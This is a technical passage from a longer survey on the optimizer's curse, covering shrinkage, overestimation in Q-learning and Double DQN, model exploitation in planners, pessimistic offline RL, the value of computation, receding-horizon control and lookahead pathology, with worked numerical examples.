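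One way to get the prior is empirical Bayes, which estimates it from the options themselves. A comment on the same post describes ten boxes of coins, each with a label. For nine of them, the label is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, which gives 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The tenth box has a label of 50 and practically no noise. The box labelled 60 looks best, but each of the nine noisy boxes actually holds 45 coins, so choosing the box labelled 60 gives a value gap of 15 and a regret of 5.

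The agent could have avoided this mistake using only the labels. Their variance is about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5. That leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the agent should keep about 7% of each label's distance from the average of 48.6. The label of 60 then becomes 49.4, just below the reliable 50. But nine boxes give only a rough estimate of the variance, and slightly different labels could have reversed the choice.

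Companies face the same problem when they run thousands of A/B tests (randomised comparisons between two versions of a product) and launch the versions that did best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an empirical Bayes method developed at Meta that adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In simulations and real tests, it reduced bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. An earlier version by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) explains that the method was motivated by the sensitivity of Bayesian results to the prior, which is arguably greater after selection.

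An agent may need less accurate estimates to choose well than to forecast well. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) finds that, as data accumulate, the regret from selecting units by empirical Bayes falls to zero faster than the error in their estimated values. Too much shrinkage can still increase regret. *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (2022) compares a moderate shrinkage rule with one that pools all the groups. The moderate rule's worst-case regret is always less than twice that of pooling, but pooling's can be many times that of the moderate rule when the groups really differ. *Valuing Winners* (2026) concludes that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate estimate of the winner's value or the lowest regret.

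### Taking a maximum at every step

Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, considers a decision tree in which chance first determines the agent's situation, and the agent then chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs. Taking the higher estimate in each situation and averaging over the situations overestimates the tree's value, even if each choice is the best one given the available information.

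Suppose both options are worth 0 in every situation and the errors are standard normal. The higher of two estimates averages 0.56, so the tree appears to be worth about 0.56. Averaging over more situations doesn't help, because every number in the average has the same upward bias. A 2007 paper by Gelman, Rogard and Lu proposed two remedies. One was a hierarchical Bayesian model, which shrinks the estimates as above. The other was the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to estimate the bias.

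In a longer task, each overestimate becomes an input to the one before it. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when the estimates in s′ contain errors. If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high on average by

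$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.06. If the same is true in every state and each update introduces new errors of the same size, the total bias b satisfies b = 0.06 + 0.9b, so b = 0.6, six times the largest error in any single update.

The bias disappears if the best action is so much better than the others that errors cannot change the ranking. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected it to be small in games, where few moves are good, and large in navigation, where many small movements lead to almost equally good places.

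They also showed how the bias could make a policy fail. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. Far from the goal, one step of progress raises the discounted value only slightly, so a small overestimate can make a more distant state look better than a closer one. They calculated that on a path of 60 steps with five actions, Q-learning should be expected to fail unless ε stays below about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor.

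In Thrun and Schwartz's experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They tried six ways of approximating Q. Even with the best of them, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. With one of the less successful methods, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

Using the highest estimate can also speed up learning. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) compares Q-learning with SARSA, whose target uses the estimate for the action its policy selects instead of the highest estimate. With zero-mean noise added to the targets, Q-learning still learned faster, but its values settled above the optimal ones. The noise had little effect on SARSA because it averaged out. The paper proposes starting with the maximum and gradually moving to the estimates for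 the policy's own actions.

### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separates the estimate that selects an action from the one that evaluates it. Suppose an agent divides its data at random into two sets, A and B, and makes an unbiased estimate of every option from each. It chooses the option with the highest estimate from A and reads off that option's estimate from B. The errors in B did not affect the choice, so on average B gives the chosen option's true value.

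However, B's estimate is on average lower than the best option's value if A sometimes picks an inferior option. The agent's expectation for its own choice is still correct, so the value gap is zero and the shortfall is regret.

Double Q-learning applies this idea at every step. It keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and randomly selects one to update after each experience. When it updates Q_A, its target is

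$$r + \gamma\, Q_B\!\left(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\right),$$

where arg max means the action with the highest value. Updates to Q_B reverse the roles. With tables that store every value exactly, and enough experience of every action, van Hasselt proved that both converge to the optimal values.

He first tested Double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible $1 bets and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, standard Q-learning with γ = 0.95 valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a better learning-rate schedule, the values were still near $9.60. A bias of about $1.10 per step is enough to sustain an overestimate of $22, because discounting removes only a twentieth of the overestimate at each step. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner.

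In his second test, a small grid where ordinary steps gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random, Double Q-learning earned much higher rewards than Q-learning. Yet after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer to the true 0.36 than Q-learning's, so an agent can have a better policy without a much smaller value gap.

#### The Atari experiments

It was unclear whether the bias mattered in large problems until *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) measured it in DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learns Atari games from the screen and estimates Q with a neural network. The games were deterministic, which removed one source of error.

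The bias can also arise without random noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if m actions are equally good, the errors in their estimates sum to zero, and the average squared error is C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For example, with two actions and errors of +1 and −1, it is too high by exactly 1.

They trained DQN on each game for 200 million frames, which took about a week on one processor. At regular intervals they ran it for 125,000 steps and averaged its value estimates. They then ran the best policy it had learned and averaged the discounted rewards that followed each state. Comparing the two averages directly measures the difference between planned and achieved value. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts.

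Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the older copy of the network that DQN already keeps to make its targets more stable. The current network chooses the action and the older copy evaluates it. This brought the estimates much closer to the actual returns. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

In the games Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN learned much more stably. This supports the view that overestimation caused the poor play. But overestimation did not always hurt performance. DQN overestimated slightly in Pong and still played optimally, and in Centipede Double DQN scored about half as much as DQN.

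Double DQN removes only part of the bias. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that it still overestimated in all of 57 Atari games except Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN evaluates the chosen action with an older copy of the same network, so the two tend to make the same errors. Their method instead trains two value functions that evaluate each other's choices. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47, for an overall improvement of 31%.

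Making the two estimates more independent reduced overestimation further but did not always improve play. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two entirely separate networks, the estimates often became too low, and the overall improvement over Double DQN fell to 23%. Giving each of those networks its own data reduced overestimation even more but substantially lowered the scores, perhaps because each network had less experience to learn from.

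More data reduces the bias slowly. For a simple problem with k noisy actions, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that after n episodes Q-learning's overestimate is at least of the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k\log k}{n}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. Methods also differ in the direction of their error. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) finds that with many actions Double Q-learning's estimates are too low, while those of most other methods are too high. Its own method has a setting that moves the bias from negative to positive, but the best setting depends on the number of actions.

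### Planners that find their models' errors

A planner that uses a learned model chooses among possible sequences of actions in the same way, but it has many more options. If some actions look good only because the model is wrong about them, a more thorough search is more likely to find them. With standard normal errors and 256 equally good plans, the chosen plan's estimate would be about 2.8 too high, compared with 0.85 for three plans.

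*RENEW* (2026) describes the result, known as model exploitation, in which a policy achieves high predicted returns through transitions that the model gets wrong, and these returns do not carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a value inversion, in which the model and the real environment rank policies in opposite orders. Under this definition, a model that overestimates every policy equally is inaccurate but not exploitable.

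*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tests the effect of searching harder. Its robot planner starts from a plan that imitates earlier behaviour, generates 256 variations, and rates them with a scorer learned from preference labels. Harder search reduced the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scorer, it maintained or improved the return on all but one task, so the losses came mainly from the learned scorer. The true return fell fastest with a scorer trained on 300 human labels.

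Random changes to the original plan usually made it worse, and choosing the variation with the highest score recovered only part of the loss. Searching helped in the window task because the changes lowered true return by only 0.33 standard deviations, while selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0.

The failures took two forms. In a drawer task, the scorer's rating of the robot's behavior rose sharply as the true return fell, apparently because the planner had reached states that the scorer overrated. In a plate-sliding task, and with human labels, the scorer's rating fell along with the true return. The researchers interpret this second form as a repeated optimizer's curse, in which each new plan looks good when the planner selects it but worse at the next step, when the planner selects another.

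*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) cites a case from earlier work by Boney and colleagues. As the planner optimized its plan within a single search, the true return fell while the predicted return stayed high.

A positive gap between predicted and achieved return does not by itself show that the planner exploited its model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the discounted return predicted for each executed plan with the return that followed. Planners that improved plans by following gradients and planners that used random sampling all overestimated the return by about 2. The researchers attribute this shared overestimate to the value function, which they had fitted towards the upper end of the possible returns. They found no evidence that their main gradient-based planner exploited the model more than sampling did.

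*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only a small gap between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The paper suggests that the short planning horizon limited the errors and that replanning at every step corrected some of them. It cautions that models of other environments might be less accurate.

Value estimates can also be too high on physical robots. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines five tasks in which a person could step in to correct the robot. During poor stretches of behaviour, an existing method's value estimates were on average 0.019 to 0.114 higher than the return that followed. These figures come from successful episodes that included human help, so they probably understate how much the method overestimated what the robot would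 have achieved alone.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that can act in the world is likely to try an action it overrates, get less than it expected and lower its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from existing records and cannot test its estimates by acting. An overestimate of an action that rarely appears in the records can therefore persist, and Q-learning's updates pass it back to earlier states. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) attributes accumulating error and considerable overestimation to such actions.

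The usual response is to make uncertain estimates deliberately low. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one method, pessimistic value iteration, which calculates

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = r_m(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_m\!\left[\,V_{\text{low}}(s')\,\right] - \Gamma(s,a).$$

The first two terms are the reward the agent's model predicts and the average pessimistic value of the next state under that model. The penalty Γ is small where the agent has a lot of data and large where it has little.

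For example, suppose the records contain 100 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.6, and 4 trials of action B, with an average of 0.8. If the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials, it is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. The pessimistic estimates are then 0.5 and 0.3, so the agent chooses A.

If every action's true value is within that action's penalty of its original estimate, this rule limits the regret to twice the best action's penalty. The chosen action is worth at least its pessimistic estimate, which is at least as high as the best action's pessimistic estimate. The best action's pessimistic estimate is at most twice its penalty below its true value. An agent that chooses by the original estimates has a regret of at most the best action's penalty plus the chosen action's penalty. The chosen action's penalty can be very large, because the agent may know almost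 nothing about that action.

This is why *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) emphasises how much the data must cover for each approach. The guarantees for an agent without pessimism require data that cover every policy it might consider. A pessimistic agent can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if coverage of other policies is poor.

The drawback is that the agent avoids unfamiliar actions that may be excellent. If B is worth 0.8, the agent above loses 0.2 every time it chooses A, and it can never discover the mistake from a fixed dataset. Its planned value is also too low. It plans on 0.5 from A, which has averaged 0.6, so its value gap is −0.1 if that average is right. *A Tutorial* (2025) similarly notes that conservative Q-learning, which pushes its value estimates down during training, can make those estimates very inaccurate even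 though the resulting policy has a performance guarantee.

Pessimism is also common in agents that keep collecting data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes clipped double Q-learning, which trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates in each target. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) relates many pessimistic methods to robust optimisation, in which an agent looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable model it considers possible.

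How pessimism varies between options may matter more than its amount, because a penalty can change the agent's choice only if it differs between options. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study tasks with symmetries, such as moving a robot arm to targets in different directions. If the records cover some directions better than others, the penalties give equivalent movements different estimated values. They prove that a mildly pessimistic value function that breaks the symmetry can generalise worse to new situations than a very pessimistic one that preserves it.

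## Planning that stops before the end

An agent can know exactly how its environment works and still not know what its options are worth. The rules of chess determine the value of every position, but no player or computer can carry out the full calculation. Ilut and Valchev (2024), in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, point out that standard economic models assume people already know the best plan for problems that trained economists struggle to solve. In Ilut and Valchev's model, people know every relevant fact about their environment but are uncertain about the value function. They learn about it by reasoning, which takes effort, and by seeing how their past choices turned out.

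An agent like this has no model error, but it can still have evaluation error. It can also mispredict its own behavior, including its later thinking if it keeps thinking as it acts.

### What later thinking adds

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) gives an example with two rooms, one with two boxes and one with five. Each box holds an unknown amount of money, drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent chooses a room, opens one box there and keeps the money. If it must pick a box without looking inside, the two rooms are equally good. If it can look inside the boxes after choosing a room, the room with five boxes is better, because the best of five amounts tends to be larger than the best of two.

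Suppose the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A box opened without inspection is worth 50 on average. The largest of n amounts averages 100n/(n + 1), so an agent that inspects every box gets an average of 66.7 in the smaller room and 83.3 in the larger one.

An agent with less time might inspect only two of the five boxes. It keeps the larger amount if that is above 50, and otherwise takes one of the other three boxes without inspecting it. Both amounts are below 50 in a quarter of cases, and the agent then gets 50 on average. In the remaining cases the larger amount averages 77.8, so the overall average is 70.8. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

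| Boxes inspected | Room with two boxes | Room with five boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| 3 | – | 76.6 |
| 4 | – | 80.6 |
| 5 | – | 83.3 |

Sezener and Dayan call the value with no further inspection the static value, and the value with every box inspected the dynamic value. In a planning problem, the boxes correspond to actions in situations n steps ahead, and looking inside a box corresponds to working out what such an action is worth. The agent does not know these optimal values, Q(s, a), but its thinking so far gives it a probability distribution over them. The static value is

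$$\phi_0(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)], \qquad \phi_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} \phi_{n-1}(s',a')\,\right].$$

The agent first replaces every uncertain Q with its average, and then works backwards, choosing the action with the highest value at each step. For the dynamic value, it instead works backwards separately for each possible Q, and takes the average at the end:

$$U_0(s,a) = Q(s,a), \qquad U_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} U_{n-1}(s',a')\,\right], \qquad \psi_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[U_n(s,a)].$$

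If each action has only one possible result and no rewards arrive along the way, φ is the maximum of the averages and ψ is the average of the maximums.

Sezener and Dayan prove that if the agent does a finite amount of further thinking before it takes the n actions, the expected value lies between φ and ψ. It can't be lower than φ because further thinking leaves the estimate for the plan that looks best now unchanged on average, and the agent switches only to a plan with a higher estimate. It can't be higher than ψ because ψ is the average value of always choosing the best option, and no choice is worth more than the best option.

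An agent that plans on the static value but will keep thinking therefore undervalues its position. If it enters the larger room expecting 50 and then inspects every box, it gets 83.3, a value gap of −33.3. Its estimate for a box opened without inspection was right on average, so the whole gap comes from failing to foresee its own later thinking. Planning on the dynamic value can cause the opposite error. An agent that expects 83.3 but has time to inspect only two boxes gets 70.8, an overestimate of 12.5.

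Undervaluing later thinking can also lead to bad choices. The rooms have equal static values, so the agent might enter the smaller one. It would expect 50 and get 66.7, which is 16.7 less than it would have got in the larger room. Suppose instead that it is in the larger room and can pay 5 to inspect the boxes. If it ignores how it would use the information, it counts only the cost and declines. It then expects and gets 50, so its value gap is zero, but its regret is 28.3.

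### Planning as if nothing more will be observed

The same undervaluation occurs when an agent's plan leaves out information it will get from the world instead of from thinking. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares two agents that must infer the state of their environment from observations. One plans for how later observations will change its choices. The other chooses each action as if it would observe nothing more, although it does update its beliefs when observations arrive. Wei shows that the second agent never calculates a higher value than the first.

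Wei also limits how much one observation can add to the second agent's value. If R_max is the largest possible reward and IG is the expected information gain, a measure of how much the observation will change the agent's beliefs, the increase is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{IG}}.$$

With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and an information gain of 0.02, the limit is 2, while no policy can have a value above 10. An observation that cannot change the agent's beliefs has an information gain of zero and adds nothing.

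Active inference, a theory of behaviour that originated in neuroscience, uses planners of the second kind but adds a bonus for expected information gain. Wei proves a smaller upper bound on regret with the bonus than without it. The proof assumes that rewards are large enough to keep the agent from collecting information for its own sake. Even then, the regret itself may not be lower, because the proof compares only the upper bounds.

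### Choosing what to think about

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) describes a chess player in a tournament who has found a pawn move that looks best so far. She could examine it further, examine her best alternative, look for moves she has missed, or save her time for later in the game.

Russell and Wefald's *Do the Right Thing* (1991) developed a theory of such decisions, called rational metareasoning, which treats each computation as an action the agent can choose. The decision theorist Ronald Howard had shown in 1966 how to calculate the value of information to a decision-maker, and Russell and Wefald applied the idea to the results of an agent's own thinking. A computation usually has value only if it leads the agent to act differently.

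Sezener and Dayan define the value of a computation c as the expected rise in the agent's highest estimate:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_a f(a \mid \text{after } c)\right] - \max_a f(a \mid \text{now}),$$

where f is either the static or the dynamic value. Suppose one move is worth 50 for certain, and another is equally likely to be worth 20 or 60. The agent's highest estimate is now 50. If it works out the second move's value, it will choose that move half the time and get 60, and otherwise get 50. The average is 55, so the computation is worth 5. It is worth doing if the time it takes costs less than that. If the second move could be worth at most 45, the computation would be worth nothing, because no result could change the choice.

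A common rule is to stop thinking when no single computation is worth its cost. The ideal rule would consider whole sequences of computations, but finding the best sequence is a harder problem than the original one. Sezener cites a 2015 proof of this by Lin and colleagues for a general class of problems, and notes that an agent which tried to metareason perfectly could do worse than one which didn't metareason at all. A little metareasoning can still help, so practical methods usually value one computation at a time. (Another response is to score whole programs instead of individual choices about what to compute.)

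### Taking credit for noise

The value of a computation depends on the agent's own estimates, so it is subjective too. If the estimates are calibrated given what the agent has worked out so far, each option's estimate stays the same on average after further thinking, because an agent that expected an estimate to rise should already have raised it. The highest estimate can still rise on average, because further thinking can change which option has the highest estimate. In the chess example, the second move's estimate is 40 before the computation and averages 40 afterwards, while the highest estimate rises from 50 to an average of 55.

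If the estimates are not calibrated, the highest one can rise without the choice improving. Suppose two moves are both worth 0, and the agent's estimates start at 0. The agent's thinking consists of flipping a coin for each move, adding 1 to the estimate for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. The highest estimate is 1 if at least one coin lands heads, which has probability 0.75, and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The agent counts this as a gain from thinking, but its choice is no better. The apparent gain comes from selecting the highest estimate, which favours upward errors. A calibrated agent would recognise that the coins carry no information and leave both estimates at 0.

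Real thinking usually mixes information with noise. In the earlier example of three options with equally variable values and errors, error made up half of the highest raw estimate on average. An agent that started with estimates of 0 and trusted the raw estimates would therefore believe, on average, that thinking had gained it twice as much as it really had.

Much of the literature, including Russell and Wefald, uses a different baseline, subtracting the new estimate of the option that used to look best instead of its old estimate. Sezener proves that for computations about the immediately available actions, the two definitions agree if the agent's estimates stay the same on average. They can differ if thinking shifts the estimates systematically. If an hour of thought raises every estimate by 3 points, the hour gets credit for 3 points under the old baseline and none under the new one. The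 new baseline does not solve the coin problem. The old choice's new estimate still averages 0 and the highest new estimate still averages 0.5, so the coin flips still get credit for 0.5.

Thinking can also change what an agent wants. Sezener mentions Aesop's fox, which decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Suppose the fox valued the grapes at 10 and walking away at 3, and now values the grapes at 0. The old baseline gives this thought a value of 3 − 10 = −7, while the new one gives it 3 − 0 = 3. The new baseline can never give a negative value, because the highest new estimate is at least as high as any other.

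The new baseline has another weakness when the agent uses static values to plan more than one step ahead. Suppose going right is worth 50 for certain, while going left leads to a choice between two actions, each equally likely to be worth 40 or 80. The static value of going left is 60, so the agent prefers left. Computing the value of one left-hand action can't change that preference, because the other would still have an estimate of 60. The new baseline therefore gives each computation a value of zero, and the agent stops thinking. The old baseline gives the first computation a value of 10. Half the time the agent finds an 80, and otherwise it can take the other action, still estimated at 60, so the highest estimate averages 70. If the agent finds a 40, it should also compute the value of the other action, since two 40s would make going right the best choice. Doing so raises the overall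 average to 72.5.

Sezener and Dayan use a similar example to prove that a planner using the new baseline and static values can stop too early, even with unlimited time. The two baselines agree when the planner uses dynamic values. Sezener and Dayan also prove that always choosing the computation with the highest value gives the largest one-step reduction in the regret the agent expects. This expected regret depends on the agent's beliefs about Q, so a wrong prior can make it differ from the true regret.

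The idea was tested in Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. A popular version, UCT, balances simulating promising actions against simulating actions it has rarely tried. This balance suits an agent that experiences the real outcome of every trial. Simulated losses do the agent no harm, so UCT can favor promising actions too strongly and run too few simulations of actions that look poor.

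One test measured true regret on a tree with 128 possible endings, using at most 128 simulations. When the values of the endings were correlated, Sezener and Dayan's method with static values beat all its competitors, partly because it could exploit the correlations. When the values were independent, it tied for first place. They also tested the static and dynamic versions on peg solitaire, where the player tries to remove as many pegs as possible. The static version did best with small numbers of simulations. With large numbers, the dynamic version matched the best competing method and beat the rest. This fits the theory, since static values are more accurate when few simulations remain. The method requires a lot of computation, so Sezener and Dayan recommend it mainly for problems in which each simulation does too.

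### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Many planners look N steps ahead, carry out the first step of the best plan they find, and then plan again, without calculating the value of further thought. Engineers call this receding horizon control or model predictive control. Grüne and Rantzer (2008), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, compare the cost of the N-step plan with the total cost of the behaviour that results from replanning.

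They assume that the planner knows exactly how the system behaves and that costs are never negative. Let V_∞(x) be the lowest possible total cost from state x, V_N(x) the lowest cost over the next N steps, and V_∞^{μ_N}(x) the total cost of replanning at every step. Then

$$V_N(x) \;\le\; V_\infty(x) \;\le\; V_\infty^{\mu_N}(x).$$

The N-step plan leaves out every cost beyond the horizon, so its total cost is never higher than that of the best infinite plan. Replanning can't achieve a lower cost than the best infinite plan, because no policy can. If we count cost as negative reward, the planner's value gap is therefore zero or positive.

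The gap between the value an agent plans on and the value its policy achieves can be infinite. Suppose a machine has a fault that costs 1 at every step until the agent repairs it, and the repair costs 5 once. The best policy is to repair it immediately, for a total cost of 5. An agent that looks 4 steps ahead finds that waiting costs 4 and repairing costs 5, so it waits. It makes the same comparison at every step and never repairs the machine, so its total cost grows without limit while the cost it plans on stays at 4. An agent that looks 6 steps ahead repairs the machine immediately, because waiting would cost 6.

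Grüne and Rantzer give a condition that rules out such endless delay. Let x be the current state, x′ the next one and ℓ the cost of the step between them. Suppose there is a number α between 0 and 1 such that, in every state,

$$V_N(x') - V_{N-1}(x') \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\,\ell.$$

In other words, when the horizon moves forward by one step, the newly visible cost is at most a fraction 1 − α of the cost the agent has just paid. They then prove that

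$$\alpha\, V_\infty^{\mu_N}(x) \;\le\; V_N(x).$$

The plan's cost at x is ℓ + V_{N−1}(x′), which by the condition is at least V_N(x′) + αℓ. So each time the agent incurs a cost ℓ, the cost of its current plan falls by at least αℓ. The plan's cost starts at V_N(x) and is never negative, so these reductions total at most V_N(x), and the agent's total cost is at most V_N(x)/α. With α = 0.8 and a planned cost of 100, the total cost will be between 100 and 125. Since V_N is at most V_∞, the lowest possible cost, the total is also at most 25% above V_∞.

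The same thing appears in the agent's temporal-difference error. Without discounting, this error equals the old planned cost minus the new one minus ℓ, and the condition requires it to be at least −(1 − α)ℓ. In the repair example, the planned cost stays at 4 and ℓ is 1, so the error is −1 at every step and α is 0.

Such warning signs are easy to check because the planner already computes all the numbers needed. In *Trajectory based suboptimality estimates for receding horizon controllers*, Grüne and Pannek use this kind of information to estimate suboptimality while the controller is running, along the path it actually follows.

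Grüne and Rantzer also show how long a horizon is enough. Suppose that, for every length up to N, the best plan costs at most g + 1 times as much as its first step, with a matching condition on one-step and two-step plans. Replanning then costs more than the lowest possible total by at most the fraction

$$\frac{g^{N}}{(g+1)^{N-2} - g^{N}},$$

provided the denominator is positive. With g = 1, the excess is at most 14% for a horizon of 5 steps and 0.4% for 10. With g = 4, the formula guarantees nothing below 15 steps, then limits the excess to 40% at 20 steps and 3% at 30. A small g means that the immediate cost is a good guide to the costs still to come. The formula is cautious. In the repair example it gives no guarantee for horizons below 10 steps, although 6 are enough.

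Planners often add an estimate of the costs beyond the horizon. If that estimate equals the lowest possible cost from the state where the plan ends, even a one-step plan is optimal. In the repair example, an estimate of 5 for a faulty machine and 0 for a working one makes waiting cost 1 + 5 = 6, so the agent makes the repair. Grüne and Rantzer show that the error of an approximate estimate determines the guaranteed limit on the loss, provided the estimate fits the step costs in a suitable way. They also cite earlier work on linear systems, which found that a longer horizon does not always improve the result when the planner uses such an estimate.

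### Woodford's finite-horizon planners

Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, applies the same kind of planning to households and firms. His inspiration was programs for chess and Go, which search some moves ahead and use a learned value function to judge the positions they reach. In his model, a household in period t plans its spending for the next k periods to maximise

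$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\,\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+k} \beta^{\tau-t}\, u(C_\tau) + \beta^{k+1} v(B_{t+k+1})\right].$$

Here u(C_τ) is the benefit from spending C in period τ, β is the discount factor, and v(B) is the household's estimate of what its remaining wealth B will be worth after the plan ends. (The full model also includes disturbances that affect how urgently the household wants to spend.)

Planning can use detailed information about the present situation, but the computation grows quickly with each extra period planned. The value function is quick to use, but the household learns it by averaging over past experience, so it must group many different situations together. With a perfect value function, the household would only need to look one step ahead.

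The household carries out only the first period of its plan. One period later, it can see one period further and usually makes a different plan. Its original calculation instead assumes that next period it will plan only k − 1 periods ahead, then k − 2, and so on, so that every plan ends on the same date. This error results from its limited planning because, as Woodford explains, the household could not predict its later plans correctly without working out what happens beyond its horizon.

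Woodford shows that households with a finite planning horizon make the same choices as households that plan for the infinite future, provided that nothing disturbs the economy and they have learned the correct value function for it. Their choices can differ when something new happens, especially if its effects lie beyond the planning horizon.

Woodford's main example is a central bank that promises to keep interest rates low. In standard models with unlimited foresight, the effect on output and inflation today grows without limit as the promise gets longer, which many economists find implausible. In Woodford's model, lengthening the promise increases its immediate effect only up to the planning horizon. If households and firms plan two years ahead, a three-year promise has the same immediate effect as a ten-year promise. This makes the model's predictions more plausible, but it does not directly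 measure how far ahead people plan.

The model gives an odd result if the bank promises low rates forever, because households keep using a value function that was correct under the old policy but is wrong under the new one, even on average. Woodford therefore lets them revise it. Each period, the household calculates the value its current plan implies for different levels of wealth, and moves its stored estimates part of the way towards the new values. For example, with a step size of 0.1, a stored value of 100 and a new estimate of 120 give a revised value of 102.

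### When searching deeper makes choices worse

More planning usually helps. Faster hardware let the chess computer Deep Blue search more deeply, which was a major reason for its success. But in the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games, called P-games, in which deeper search led to worse decisions. This effect is known as lookahead pathology.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two players take turns, each position offers two moves, and the values of neighbouring positions are independent. The player about to move wins in 61.8% of positions, the proportion that stays the same at every level of such a game. A program judges each position as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time at every depth. It treats a position as won if at least one move leads to a position it judges lost for the opponent.

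Suppose one of the program's two moves wins and the other loses. If the program evaluates the two resulting positions directly, and picks at random when they look the same, it chooses the winning move 90% of the time. The results below show how often it chooses the winning move when it searches further and works backwards from deeper positions.

| Extra levels of search | Chance of choosing the winning move |
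|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 81% |

The program has a perfect model of the rules and calculates correctly from its evaluations, but a single wrong evaluation deeper in the tree can reverse the result for the position above it. For example, a position is lost only if both moves from it lead to wins for the opponent, so misjudging either one makes the position look won. With one extra level of search, the program misjudges 19% of lost positions instead of 10%. It misjudges fewer won positions, about 7%, but not few enough to offset the increase.

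The result depends on the program judging deeper positions no more accurately than shallower ones. If it misjudged only 5% of positions one level deeper, searching that extra level would raise its success rate to 93%. A search that reached the end of the game would make no mistakes.

*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes later work by Nau and colleagues, who brought together several explanations of the effect in 2010. They found that it was strongest in games with three features:

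- Each position offers many moves.
- Nearby positions have weakly related values.
- The program's evaluation takes only a few distinct values.

The example above has the last two features in extreme form. In most real games, nearby positions have more similar values, and good programs distinguish many degrees of advantage. Nau and colleagues found that the pathology was not widespread in real games but occurred in some parts of chess and in some variants of the board game Kalah. Other researchers have observed it in single-agent problems, so it does not require an opponent.

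*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* finds that UCT, too, can choose worse actions with more search in a family of artificial games. This decline cannot continue forever, because UCT finds the best action with unlimited simulations.

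## Mispredicting one's own later choices

An agent gets a plan's expected value only if it carries the plan out. Even an agent that knows its environment exactly and calculates correctly can overvalue a plan, because it may later choose differently. In the two-job example, the agent planned to finish the ambitious job but quit half the time. One well-studied reason an agent might quit is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits.

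### Putting off a parcel

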